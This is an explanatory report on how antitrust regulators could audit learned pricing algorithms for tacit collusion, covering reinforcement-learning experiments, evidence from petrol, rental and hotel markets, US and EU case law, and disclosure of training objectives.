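# What an antitrust regulator would need to audit a learned pricing policy

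## Pricing policies that learn, and how they can raise prices without an agreement

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set or recommend a firm's prices. Hotels and airlines have used such software for decades, and online shops, petrol stations and landlords have since adopted it. According to the San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (2026), AI-powered pricing has grown rapidly and now reaches many sectors. Any such system uses a pricing policy, which is a rule that maps what the firm observes to the price it charges. A programmer can write that rule by hand, but increasingly a program learns it from past data or by trial and error. A rule learned this way is called a learned pricing policy.

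Antitrust law punishes rivals who agree on prices, but it mostly leaves alone a firm that sets a high price on its own, even when its rivals charge the same. In experiments, learned pricing policies have settled on prices well above the competitive level, although nobody instructed them to collude and the firms exchanged no messages. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high by reacting to each other, without communication or agreement. A regulator that suspects tacit collusion may find no secret meetings or incriminating emails, so it would need to audit the algorithm itself.

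### What a pricing policy takes in and puts out

Vendors of pricing software publish little about how their products work. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) lists the inputs named in vendors' promotional material: the firm's own prices, rivals' prices, sales volumes, costs and general market conditions. The software trains on past data on these inputs, then takes in live data, sets a price, and uses the resulting sales as further input. Vendors state that a large majority of customers let it run without human intervention.

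Where stock is limited, as with hotel rooms or flats, the number of empty units also affects the price. A pricing policy can recommend a price instead of setting it. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) describes software that recommends a rent to property managers for each type of flat and length of lease. Managers reportedly accept the recommendation 80 to 90% of the time.

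The simplest policies are fixed rules. An online seller might tell its software to stay one cent below the cheapest rival and never price below cost. Anyone who reads the rule knows what it will do, and it does not change with experience. Even so, *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) presents a model in which simple algorithms that respond to rivals' prices raise the general price level, although every firm is competing. Roughly, a firm has little reason to cut its price if it expects a faster rival to undercut the new price within minutes.

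In reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies a goal, usually the firm's own profit, and a set of allowed prices. The program tries prices, records the resulting profit, and learns to use the profitable ones more often. No one writes the policy by hand, and it may keep changing while in use. But an engineer can switch off the learning and save a copy. This frozen policy gives the same price, or the same distribution of prices, whenever the input is the same.

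A firm can also use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to set prices. The firm describes the product and the goal in ordinary words and supplies recent prices and sales as text. The model returns a price, often with a written explanation. It needs no trial-and-error training in the market, and economists have begun to test such models for collusion too.

### The standard experiment

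Much of what economists know about learned policies and high prices comes from one artificial market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built it, and many later studies reuse it with small changes. Two firms sell similar but not identical products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. In every round both firms set a price at the same moment. Buyers then divide between firm 1, firm 2 and buying nothing, according to the logit formula, a standard model of consumer choice:

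$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here q₁ is the share of buyers who choose firm 1, and p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. Each product has quality a = 2, the appeal of buying nothing is a₀ = 0, and μ = 0.25 measures how different the products seem to buyers. As μ falls towards zero, buyers treat the products as interchangeable and buy the cheaper one. A firm's profit in a round is (p − 1) × q.

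The formula gives two benchmark prices. The Nash price, at which no firm gains by changing its own price for one round, is the competitive benchmark, and any price above it is supracompetitive. The Nash margin over cost for two identical firms is μ/(1 − q), which gives a price of about 1.47. The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit. A single owner of both products would lose nothing when a customer switched between them, so the margin rises to μ/(1 − 2q) and the price to about 1.92.

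If both firms charge 1.78, each earns about 0.323 a round. If one of them drops to 1.60, it earns about 0.355 in that round and its rival earns about 0.225. Two firms that looked only one round ahead would undercut each other until they reached 1.47. A high price can last if a cut today brings lower prices tomorrow, or if neither firm finds out that a cut would raise its profit. Economists still argue over which of these explains the experiments.

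Each firm's price comes from its own copy of tabular Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning methods. The program chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 to 1.97. Its memory covers the two prices of the previous round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations, or states, in which it can find itself. It keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every price, 3,375 cells in all. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that state. After every round the program revises the one cell it has just used:

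$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here s is the state, a is the price charged (not the quality a in the demand formula), π is the profit just earned and s′ is the next state. The discount factor δ, 0.95 here, sets how much future profit counts, and the learning rate α, 0.15 in the main run, sets how much weight new evidence gets. If a cell stands at 6.00, the firm earns 0.323, and the best entry in the next state's row is 6.20, then the cell's new value is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.323 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03. The method is slow because each round moves one cell by a small step.

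A program that always charged the price with the highest entry would never learn about the others, so it sometimes picks a price at random. The chance of a random pick falls over time. With the main run's settings, it is still about 67% after 100,000 rounds and under 2% after a million. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and stopped each session once the best price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive rounds. The programs had no prior information about demand, and the state included the rival's last price.

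### Measuring the result: the Collusion Index

The Collusion Index places an outcome on a scale where 0 is the Nash outcome and 1 the monopoly outcome. Calvano and colleagues compute it from profits: the average profit minus the Nash profit, divided by the monopoly profit minus the Nash profit. In their market the price on which both programs most often settled together was 1.78. Per-firm profit is 0.2229 at the Nash price, 0.3375 at the monopoly price and 0.3230 at 1.78, so the calculation runs:

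(0.3230 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.87

Other researchers, including Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, put prices into the same formula. With that paper's benchmarks of 1.473 and 1.925, the same market scores (1.78 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) ≈ 0.68. For the same conduct, the profit version gives higher scores between the benchmarks, because profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and flattens out near the monopoly price. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, found that a price halfway between the benchmarks scores 0.70 on profits. They also point out that an auditor probably won't have the benchmarks, because computing them depends on demand and costs, which experimenters know because they set them.

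### What the experiments found

Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, Calvano and colleagues got an average profit-based index between 0.70 and 0.90. The main run gave 0.85. They then changed the market in one respect at a time:

| Change to the market | Collusion Index (profits) |
|---|---|
| None (main run) | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| One firm's costs a quarter of the other's | 0.71 |
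| Random swings in demand, moderate and large | 0.80 and 0.70 |
| A second firm or third firm enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| 100 possible prices in place of 15 | 0.70 |

Two further checks matter more for interpreting the result. When the programs had no memory, and so could not react to a rival's price cut, the index fell to little more than the coarse price grid alone would produce. It also fell, to 0.16, when the discount factor was lowered to 0.35, so that future profit hardly counted. The programs therefore came close to competitive pricing when high prices could not be profitable in the long run. Calvano and colleagues also forced one firm's price down and interpreted the other firm's response as a learned punishment, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute that interpretation.

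Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the high prices, training 1,024 new pairs and getting a mean price-based index of 0.668. Their results were more sensitive to the price grid than those of the 2020 study, and with 100 possible prices their index fell to 0.24. That is about 0.37 on the profit scale, still far below the 0.70 in the table, so the choice of scale does not explain the gap. The length of training may explain it, because they stopped every run after two million rounds, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited for the policies to settle.

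The most awkward problem in applying these results to real shops is how long the programs took to learn. With middling settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could do some of the training offline, but a program that relies on a simple table of values is not a commercial product.

Neural networks learn faster than tables because what they learn about one price carries over to nearby prices. An earlier attempt with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a network, was faster, but Frick (2026) judges it still too slow for a real market. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick's paper, tests a more modern method, soft actor-critic, in the same two-firm market and lets it choose any price rather than one of 15. The method could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000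 rounds, about six years at one round an hour. In 36% of simulations the high prices were mutual best responses, meaning that neither firm could profit from a one-round price cut. In the rest a cut could be profitable, though the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent.

Human sellers may also keep an algorithm from sustaining high prices. The experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let sellers choose whether to hand their pricing to an algorithm. Many did, and prices in one of the two algorithmic treatments started out higher than in the other treatments. Those prices fell in later games as sellers overrode the algorithm or undercut it.

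### Evidence from real markets

German petrol stations are the best-known case. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, such as more price changes a day and faster responses to rivals. About a fifth of stations showed at least two such shifts within four weeks. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but did not raise them at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%. (Earlier drafts gave 9% on average and 28% for pairs of stations, and the 28% is still quoted.) Once every station in a market had adopted, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by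 immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

Calder-Wang and Kim studied American rental housing from 2005 to 2019, where many landlords used the same pricing software. It came mostly from RealPage, which the US Department of Justice sued in 2024 in a case that settled in November 2025. Landlords with the software charged lower rents than others during the 2008–2010 recession and higher rents in the recovery, as one would expect if it only helped them react faster. But a statistical comparison of two models of behaviour favoured joint profit maximisation among users of the same software, and found no significant sign of it between users of different products. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the extra markup at $25 per unit a month across 4.2 million units, or about $1.5 billion a year in total, although the rounded figures multiply to about $1.3 billion.

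The rental software came from a common supplier with data from many landlords, while the experiments involve separate programs that see only public prices. The petrol stations may resemble either case, since outsiders don't know which stations bought from the same vendor. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), the size of the threat from independent self-learning algorithms in other markets remains disputed.

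### Four things an audit might try to show

An authority that opens an audit could be after any of four facts, and proof of one is often no proof of another.

Collusive intent is the aim, held by a firm or its people, of coordinating prices with rivals. Evidence of it comes from emails, contracts and the instructions that engineers gave the software. The Calvano market contains no such evidence, because each program maximised its own firm's profit, as any competitor does.

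To check whether firms exchanged information, an auditor would trace whether one firm's private records, such as its occupancy or the rents its tenants actually pay, reached a rival directly or through a shared vendor. Courts look for an agreement in the United States, and for an agreement or concerted practice in the European Union. A flow of private data may help to prove one, but it does not show that prices went up. Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol modelled firms with limited capacity and found that sharing occupancy data makes competition more intense, according to the summary in Managerial Econ's *Algorithmic Pricing Paper by some middling economist* (2026). For RealPage's software, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, try to separate the rent changes that better information alone could produce from those that would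 need coordination.

A collusive tendency is a pricing policy's disposition to sustain supracompetitive prices across a stated range of markets and rivals. The range must be stated because a policy that keeps prices high against one rival may not do so against another. Past prices are weak evidence of this tendency. Two Q-learning programs that have settled on one pair of prices visit only one of 225 states, so the sales record doesn't show what either program would do in the other 224. To find out, an auditor needs the policy itself, or at least the chance to query a frozen copy.

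Whether prices were too high is a separate question, about the market rather than the software. Answering it requires estimates of demand and cost, and finding that prices were too high does not show why. Fixed pricing rules can raise prices among competing firms, as in Brown and MacKay's model. Poor learning can also raise them. Calvano and colleagues cite an older experiment in which programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, and so could not collude, also ended up with high prices. Calder-Wang and Kim's rental study addresses only whether prices were too high. They had no access to the software, and they state that their test checks whether markups fit joint profit maximisation and does not detect an act of coordination.

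## What a court must find before it condemns a pricing algorithm

A court usually must find an act of coordination, which Calder-Wang and Kim's test could not detect. European law is slightly stricter than American law because a dominant firm can break it by charging too much, but such cases are rare. So a judge first asks whether the companies using the algorithm agreed on anything.

### Agreement under the Sherman Act

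Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Courts read this as requiring an agreement between separate firms, which can be unwritten and unspoken. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a federal appeals case about hotel prices in Atlantic City, the Third Circuit described agreement in the usual terms, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Both phrases describe people, so they don't fit two Q-learning programs that settle on a price of 1.78. They don't fit the programs' owners either, if each installed its program without expecting anything from the other.

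The Supreme Court has said that parallel pricing alone is lawful. In Brooke Group (1993), a dispute between cigarette makers, it described tacit collusion as a process "not in itself unlawful" by which firms in a concentrated market share monopoly power. In Twombly (2007) it applied the same idea to the complaint that begins a lawsuit. Customers had accused regional telephone companies of conspiring to stay out of each other's territories, and the Court dismissed the case because the complaint described similar behaviour but gave no facts that made an agreement plausible.

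In *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2015), also known as *Aircraft Check Servs. Co. v. Verizon Wireless*, the Seventh Circuit warned lawyers that "[c]ollusion is illegal only when based on agreement" (quoted by FindLaw). Customers had accused four mobile carriers of fixing the price of text messages, and they lost. After three years of access to the carriers' files, they had evidence that was equally consistent with independent parallel behaviour, according to Justia's summary. It included an internal email in which a T-Mobile executive called a price rise collusive. Judge Richard Posner didn't accept the email as a sign of an agreement because nothing suggested that the executive knew of any contact with rivals.

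Judges have given practical reasons for stopping there. Posner wrote that a ban on tacit collusion would turn antitrust law into something like public utility regulation, according to Courthouse News. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, gave the best-known reason in the First Circuit's *Clamp-all Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988). He did not think interdependent pricing was desirable, but he thought a court could hardly devise an order against it, because no firm can set its prices without considering how its competitors will probably react.

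A judge can't check whether a manager is ignoring rivals' prices, but an engineer can delete those prices from a program's inputs, and an inspector can confirm the deletion. In the Calvano market, programs without memory, which could not react to a rival, priced close to the competitive level. An order to delete rivals' prices would still be risky, because poor learning can keep prices high without any reaction to rivals, and a shop that can't see its competitors' prices can't deliberately undercut them.

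### Proving an agreement without a witness

Plaintiffs in a civil case need more evidence as the case goes on. The complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible. Each side then hands over documents and answers questions under oath in discovery. The defendants can then ask for summary judgment, which ends the case without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs. At trial, the plaintiffs must show that an agreement more likely than not existed.

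Two Supreme Court decisions set the test for summary judgment. In Monsanto (1984), a herbicide distributor claimed that the manufacturer had cut it off as part of a price-fixing scheme with other distributors. The Court required evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the parties acted independently. In Matsushita (1986), it applied the same test to American television makers who accused Japanese rivals of conspiring for two decades to sell at a loss and drive them out of the market. Because the alleged scheme made little economic sense, the Court required more persuasive evidence than usual.

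The need to show agreement makes it hard to prove collusion by examining an algorithm. An authority might force one firm's price down and see the rival's frozen policy respond with a sharp cut, then a slow return to the old high price. A cartel would behave like that, but Calvano and colleagues got the same pattern from programs that shared no plan, so the defence can cite their experiments to argue that independent action explains it. As economists get better at producing tacit collusion in the laboratory, a collusive tendency becomes weaker evidence that the companies agreed.

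Plus factors are the extra evidence that turns parallel conduct into a possible agreement. The Third Circuit lists three kinds and says there may be others: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be irrational for a firm in a competitive market, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as meetings or assurances between rivals. In a market with few sellers, the first two often prove little, because any seller has a motive to keep prices up and will hesitate to cut them if rivals are sure to match the cut. Evidence of actual contact therefore tends to decide such cases. Courts have long been wary of inferring guilt from prices. Werden's *Economic Evidence on the Existence of Collusion* notes that the Supreme Court declined in 1920 to accept an economist's "philosophical deductions" of unlawful conduct from pricing patterns.

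Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, above all agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide markets. Under this per se rule, the plaintiff does not have to show that prices rose or that the firms meant harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, where they define a market, measure the harm to competition there and weigh it against any benefits. Exchanges of information between competitors normally fall under the rule of reason. They can also serve as a plus factor, and the Third Circuit regards exchanges of current prices as especially dangerous.

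Price fixing is also a crime. A prosecutor must prove the agreement beyond reasonable doubt and, since U.S. Gypsum (1978), must also prove intent. For the hard-core cartels that the Justice Department normally prosecutes, lower courts accept proof that the defendant knowingly joined the conspiracy to establish intent. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) lists maximum penalties of ten years in prison and a $1 million fine for a person, and a $100 million fine for a company.

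### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Two appeals courts have now applied these rules to shared pricing software, both in cases about the same vendor, Cendyn. Cendyn sells hotels a program called GuestRev, which continuously takes in a hotel's prices and occupancy and recommends a rate for each room at least once a day. A hotel can set GuestRev to "autopilot", which sends the recommended rates straight to the booking system. Cendyn's marketing claimed that customers accept 90% of the recommendations.

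In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled against guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The guests had first alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors (the spokes) share a supplier or agent (the hub) and agree with one another (the rim). They dropped that claim on appeal and argued only that the separate licences between Cendyn and each hotel had together raised room prices.

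The judges found nothing in the licences that limited competition. Each licence required the hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply software, and left the hotel free to set its own prices. The judges compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels what guests want. Each hotel may then charge more for a late check-out, but the hotels still compete for guests. Even if every hotel knew that its rivals used GuestRev, choosing it would only be parallel conduct. The hotels had also signed up years apart, Caesars in late 2004 and others as late as about 2014.

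The Ninth Circuit's footnotes left open two questions that matter to an auditor. The court wrote that its analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential information with the others, which the plaintiffs had not alleged. It also declined to decide whether a firm restrains trade when it gives a third party binding control over its prices.

In July 2026 a federal appeals court allowed guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels to proceed with a claim of algorithmic price-fixing, a ruling the Las Vegas plaintiffs had failed to win. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), no federal appeals court had previously let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss. The complaint alleged that each hotel sent Cendyn its current, non-public prices and occupancy, that Cendyn's program used the pooled data to recommend prices to all of them, and that every hotel knew the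 others were doing the same. It also alleged that the hotels accepted the recommendations 90% of the time, that staff needed special permission to override a price, and that Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it did so.

The plaintiffs added figures from the state's gaming regulators. Between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. One defendant, Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, did not fit the pattern. Its prices showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose.

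The Third Circuit gave the most weight to the economics of casinos. A casino-hotel has a reason to fill its rooms even at low rates, because guests gamble. So a casino-hotel that keeps its rates high as its rooms empty out seems to act against its own interest, unless it is confident that nobody will undercut it. A former Cendyn executive had also publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion.

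Another possible explanation for the higher rates and emptier hotels is that the program was set to maximise profit on rooms, with gambling left out of its objective. Reports cited in the ruling's footnotes show gambling falling from about 72% to 55% of the industry's revenue between 2017 and 2019, while rooms grew from about 11% to 19%. Higher room prices would cause part of that shift, so the figures aren't conclusive, but they suggest that hotels had begun to treat rooms as a business in their own right. Someone who could read the program's objective could test this explanation quickly.

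The defendants argued that the hotels were unlikely to have planned together because they had adopted the software over fourteen years. The court replied that the alleged conspiracy was their continued use of the software, regardless of when each hotel started. The defendants also argued that every hotel kept the final say over its prices. The court relied on an old rule that firms that agree on prices are fixing them, even if they don't always charge those prices, and it thought 90% compliance supported an inference of agreement. The judges borrowed an example from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, to explain why using an algorithm as the intermediary changes nothing. If a man named Bob may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing strategy and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

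The two courts conflict less than Arnold & Porter's title suggests. The Las Vegas plaintiffs had abandoned the claim on which the Atlantic City plaintiffs won, and they had not alleged pooling. Both courts accept that rivals who agree to follow one program's recommendations break the law, even if the recommendations are not binding. They differ in tone on what rivals' use of the same program implies. In April 2026, before the Atlantic City ruling, the Supreme Court declined to hear the Las Vegas case.

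On paper, the result depended heavily on whether one hotel's private data affects the price the program recommends to another. Neither court knew whether it does. An auditor with access to the system could find out, for example by changing one hotel's occupancy figures and checking whether a competitor's recommended price moves. The 90% figure also needs checking, because it comes from the vendor's marketing. The actual figure for each Las Vegas hotel was not in the record, though the program's logs would probably show it.

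### What a ruling on a complaint decides

The Third Circuit decided Cornish-Adebiyi on a motion to dismiss, where judges take the plaintiffs' factual claims as true and ask whether they would plausibly add up to a violation. The court did not find that anyone fixed a price. It said expressly that it drew no conclusions about how Cendyn's program works, and noted that the plaintiffs would face a higher burden at the next stage. A case that survives a motion to dismiss can still fail, as the text-messaging case did. The Seventh Circuit let that complaint go forward in 2010, then ended the case five years later for lack of evidence.

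Under the ruling, a court in that circuit can now let plaintiffs examine the data flows and code on the strength of allegations about pooling, compliance and market behaviour. The lower court had faulted the plaintiffs for not explaining in detail how the algorithm passed information between hotels, but the appeal judges answered that outsiders can't explain proprietary software before discovery gives them access to it. According to Morrison Foerster, Daniel Glad, the Justice Department official in charge of criminal antitrust enforcement, stressed in September 2026 that the ruling came at the pleading stage of a private civil case, while prosecutors must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. He also told companies to find out what data go into their pricing tools and whether competitors' non-public information is among them.

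### Concerted practices in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers concerted practices as well as agreements. Since the 1970s, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has defined a concerted practice as coordination short of an agreement in which firms knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. Each firm must decide its own policy. It may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or will probably do, but it may not have direct or indirect contact with them that removes uncertainty about their conduct. A self-learning program that tracks public prices is therefore in much the same position as in the United States, because it adapts to competitors without any contact with them.

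Wood Pulp II (1993) set the rule for parallel prices. The Commission had fined dozens of pulp producers, most of them from outside the Community, partly because they announced similar prices at similar times each quarter. The Court held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if concertation is the only plausible explanation. The economic experts it appointed found another explanation. Buyers wanted early announcements, information spread quickly among a small circle of buyers and agents, and each producer could follow the others without any understanding between them. The Court annulled most of the decision. Experiments with learned pricing policies also help the defence under this rule, because they supply a plausible explanation other than concertation in markets where the firms use such programs.

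Eturas (2016) comes closer to pricing software. Eturas ran an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. In 2009 its administrator sent the agencies a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on discounts for online bookings, then changed the software to apply the cap. Agencies could still give larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. The Court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice. The agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself from the practice, reporting it to the authorities, or offering other evidence, such as a habit of giving larger discounts. Sending the message did not prove that an agency had read it, but a national court could infer this from other objective and consistent indications.

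The case shows that a firm's silence can be enough to condemn it, provided the firm knows what the shared system is doing to its rivals' prices as well as its own. Records of who opened which message or saw which setting could therefore matter as much as the algorithm. But the Lithuanian agencies received a plain announcement of a common limit, whereas firms that use a learned pricing policy get no such notice and may never learn that it has settled on a high price.

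Once a court has found an agreement or concerted practice, it asks whether the object was to restrict competition. Price fixing between competitors is a restriction by object, which means it is considered harmful by nature and the authority doesn't have to show that prices rose. If the object was not to restrict competition, the authority must show that the coordination had that effect, by comparing the market with what would have happened without it. Firms can defend either kind of restriction by proving that it has benefits they share with consumers, though this defence almost never works for a price cartel. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is responsible for its algorithm much as it would be for an employee.

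### Collective dominance under Article 102

Article 102 of the same treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position and requires no agreement. According to the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, the Commission adopted its first guidelines on abuses that exclude competitors on 3 September 2026 and has since withdrawn its 2009 guidance. The law firm White & Case, in *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, reports that the final text has an expanded chapter on collective dominance, in which two or more independent firms hold a dominant position together.

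The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) suggest in a footnote that authorities may find collective dominance more often as firms adopt algorithms, because software can help firms coordinate tacitly even in more complex markets. The main text adds that algorithms from online platforms or third parties may help dissimilar firms coordinate, and that AI may help firms observe each other better in markets that are not otherwise transparent. The Commission acknowledges that it and others have rarely used Article 102 to establish collective dominance.

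To establish collective dominance through tacit coordination, the European Commission looks at four things:

- whether the firms can reach a common understanding of how to coordinate, for instance around an obvious price;
- whether each can see if the others stick to it;
- whether a credible deterrent keeps each from departing from it;
- whether outside competitors or customers could upset it.

An audit of the software could contribute most to establishing whether there is a deterrent to price cuts. The Commission doesn't need to prove a threat or an actual act of retaliation, and the prospect of a return to ordinary competition may be enough. A frozen policy that answers every forced price cut with a lasting cut of its own would provide such a deterrent. If prices are high because the programs learned badly, and a rival could cut its price without any response, the deterrent is missing.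 Calvano and colleagues disagree with Lopes de Moraes and De Losso over whether the programs really punish price cuts, and that disagreement would then have legal consequences.

Collective dominance is lawful, so the authority must also prove an abuse. The guidelines deal with conduct that shuts out competitors, whereas a high price, if anything, attracts them. But the European Commission says that its principles for assessing dominance also apply to exploitative abuses, including excessive prices. To prove that a price is excessive under the Court of Justice's United Brands judgment (1978), an authority must show that it bears no reasonable relation to the economic value of the product, which requires reliable cost estimates and usually comparisons with other prices. The authority need not prove intent, because abuse is an objective concept. The guidelines don't bind the EU courts or national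 courts, so no judge has to follow the passages on algorithms.

### What California and New York changed

Two American states have passed statutes aimed at shared pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, amends the state's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. The definition covers non-confidential data as well as confidential data, a distinction that was crucial in the hotel cases. Using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy is illegal, as it probably was before. The statute also forbids anyone who uses or distributes one to coerce another person into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. This offence requires no agreement between competitors.

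AB 325 also changed what a complaint under the Cartwright Act must contain. Plaintiffs must plausibly allege a conspiracy, but they need not allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. The change does not lower the burden of proof at trial. It helps plaintiffs who have seen only the prices and the vendor's advertising reach discovery.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to residential rents. It covers software that collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents or occupancy levels. The statute calls this a coordinating function. As enacted, the law prohibits a landlord from setting rents on such recommendations knowingly or with reckless disregard, and it also applies to vendors that help landlords avoid competing. A prosecutor does not need separate proof that the landlords had an understanding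 with each other. Liability therefore depends mainly on how data moved between the landlords and the software, which an auditor can establish, whereas other laws require proof of an agreement.

Neither statute clearly covers the standard experiment, in which two firms each train their own program on public prices, because the firms share no algorithm and have pooled nothing. Section 1 and Article 101 would not apply to them, but Article 102 could if an authority showed both collective dominance and abuse.

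| Legal route | Intent | Agreement | Effect | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1, per se rule (civil) | No intent to harm; firms must have knowingly joined a common scheme | Yes, between competitors | Presumed | More likely than not |
| Sherman Act, Section 1, rule of reason (civil) | Not required, but can help a court judge the likely effect | Yes | Harm to competition in a defined market, weighed against benefits | More likely than not |
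| Sherman Act, Section 1 (criminal) | Knowing participation | Yes, in practice price fixing, bid rigging or market division | None in per se cases | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| California AB 325, coercion rule | None stated | No agreement between competitors; coercion to adopt a recommended price | None stated | More likely than not in a civil case |
| New York rent-software law, landlord's use | Knowledge or reckless disregard | No separate proof | None stated | More likely than not in a civil case |
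| EU Article 101, by object | Not required for an infringement; fines need intent or negligence | Agreement or concerted practice | None to prove | Precise and consistent evidence; doubt favours the firm |
| EU Article 101, by effect | As above | Agreement or concerted practice | Actual or likely restriction, compared with the market without the coordination | As above |
| EU Article 102, collective dominance | Not required for an infringement; fines need intent or negligence | No | Joint dominance, plus an abuse such as excessive pricing | As above |

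## Disclosure of training objectives, data and prompts

An authority can begin an audit by requesting the files that record how the firm made its pricing software, before examining the software itself. Competition agencies can usually compel documents in an investigation. The files would show what goal the engineers set, what data they used and, if the firm prices with a language model, what instructions they wrote. Because people made these choices, the files are good evidence of whether the firm intended to collude. They are weaker evidence of whether the software tends to collude, because training can produce behaviour that nobody specified.

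### What a firm could hand over

A policy that learns by reinforcement has a reward function, the formula that scores each outcome during training. The firm may first train the policy in a simulator, an artificial market with artificial rivals, and then retrain it on real sales at set intervals. A language model has a prompt, the text that describes its task.

| Item | Possible evidence of intent | Possible evidence of tendency |
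|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Weight on rivals' profits or on the general price level | Little, if it contains only the firm's own profit |
| Discount factor | Little, since every firm cares about future profit | Whether the policy could gain by giving up sales now for higher prices later |
| Inputs | Rivals' private data among them | Whether the policy can react to a rival's price cut |
| Training data and its sources | Supply by competitors or a shared vendor | The market conditions and rival behaviour it learned from |
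| Simulator | Artificial rivals that engineers built to cooperate | The reactions the policy learned to expect |
| Update schedule | Retraining ordered because prices had fallen | Whether the copy under audit is the one that set the prices |
| Prompts | Instructions to match rivals or avoid price wars | Some, if the auditor tests the exact text on the exact model |
| Design documents and messages | The reasons for each choice | Results of the firm's own tests |

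A complete disclosure for the programs in the Calvano market would fit on one page. It would state that each program's goal was its own firm's profit and list a few settings. Nothing on that page would draw a legal objection, yet the programs settled on prices well above the Nash price.

Design documents can explain why engineers chose a setting. For example, engineers might shorten the phase in which a program tries random prices because they want to stop losing money on bad prices, or because they noticed that the random cuts kept setting off price wars. Only their messages would show which reason they had. Even the second would not amount to an agreement, since a firm may lawfully hope that its rivals won't cut their prices.

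### Lawful objectives and telling ones

Every independent seller tries to maximise its own profit. A reward function that contains only the seller's own profit is lawful, and it gives an authority almost no information about where prices will end up. In the Calvano market, the same reward led to high or nearly competitive prices, depending on the discount factor.

A reward that includes a rival's profit is different. Suppose firm 1 trains its policy to maximise

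$$\pi_1 + \lambda\,\pi_2$$

where π₁ and π₂ are the two firms' profits and λ is the weight on the rival's. If both firms use the same weight, the margin that suits each of them in the standard market is μ/(1 − (1 + λ)q). With λ = 0 this is the Nash margin, and the price is 1.47. With λ = 0.5 the price is about 1.71. With λ = 1 each firm behaves as if it owned both products and charges the monopoly price of 1.92. These prices need no threats and no patience, because each firm would choose them even if it looked only one round ahead.

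An independent firm ordinarily has no reason to include a rival's profit in its reward. A firm that does so may have an innocent reason, such as owning shares in the rival, but it would have to explain it. The same applies to a vendor that trains one policy to maximise the combined revenue of competing clients, which is the case λ = 1 with the vendor in place of the single owner. The clients may not know about this objective, so the authority has to ask the vendor, and it would still need evidence that the clients understood what they had joined.

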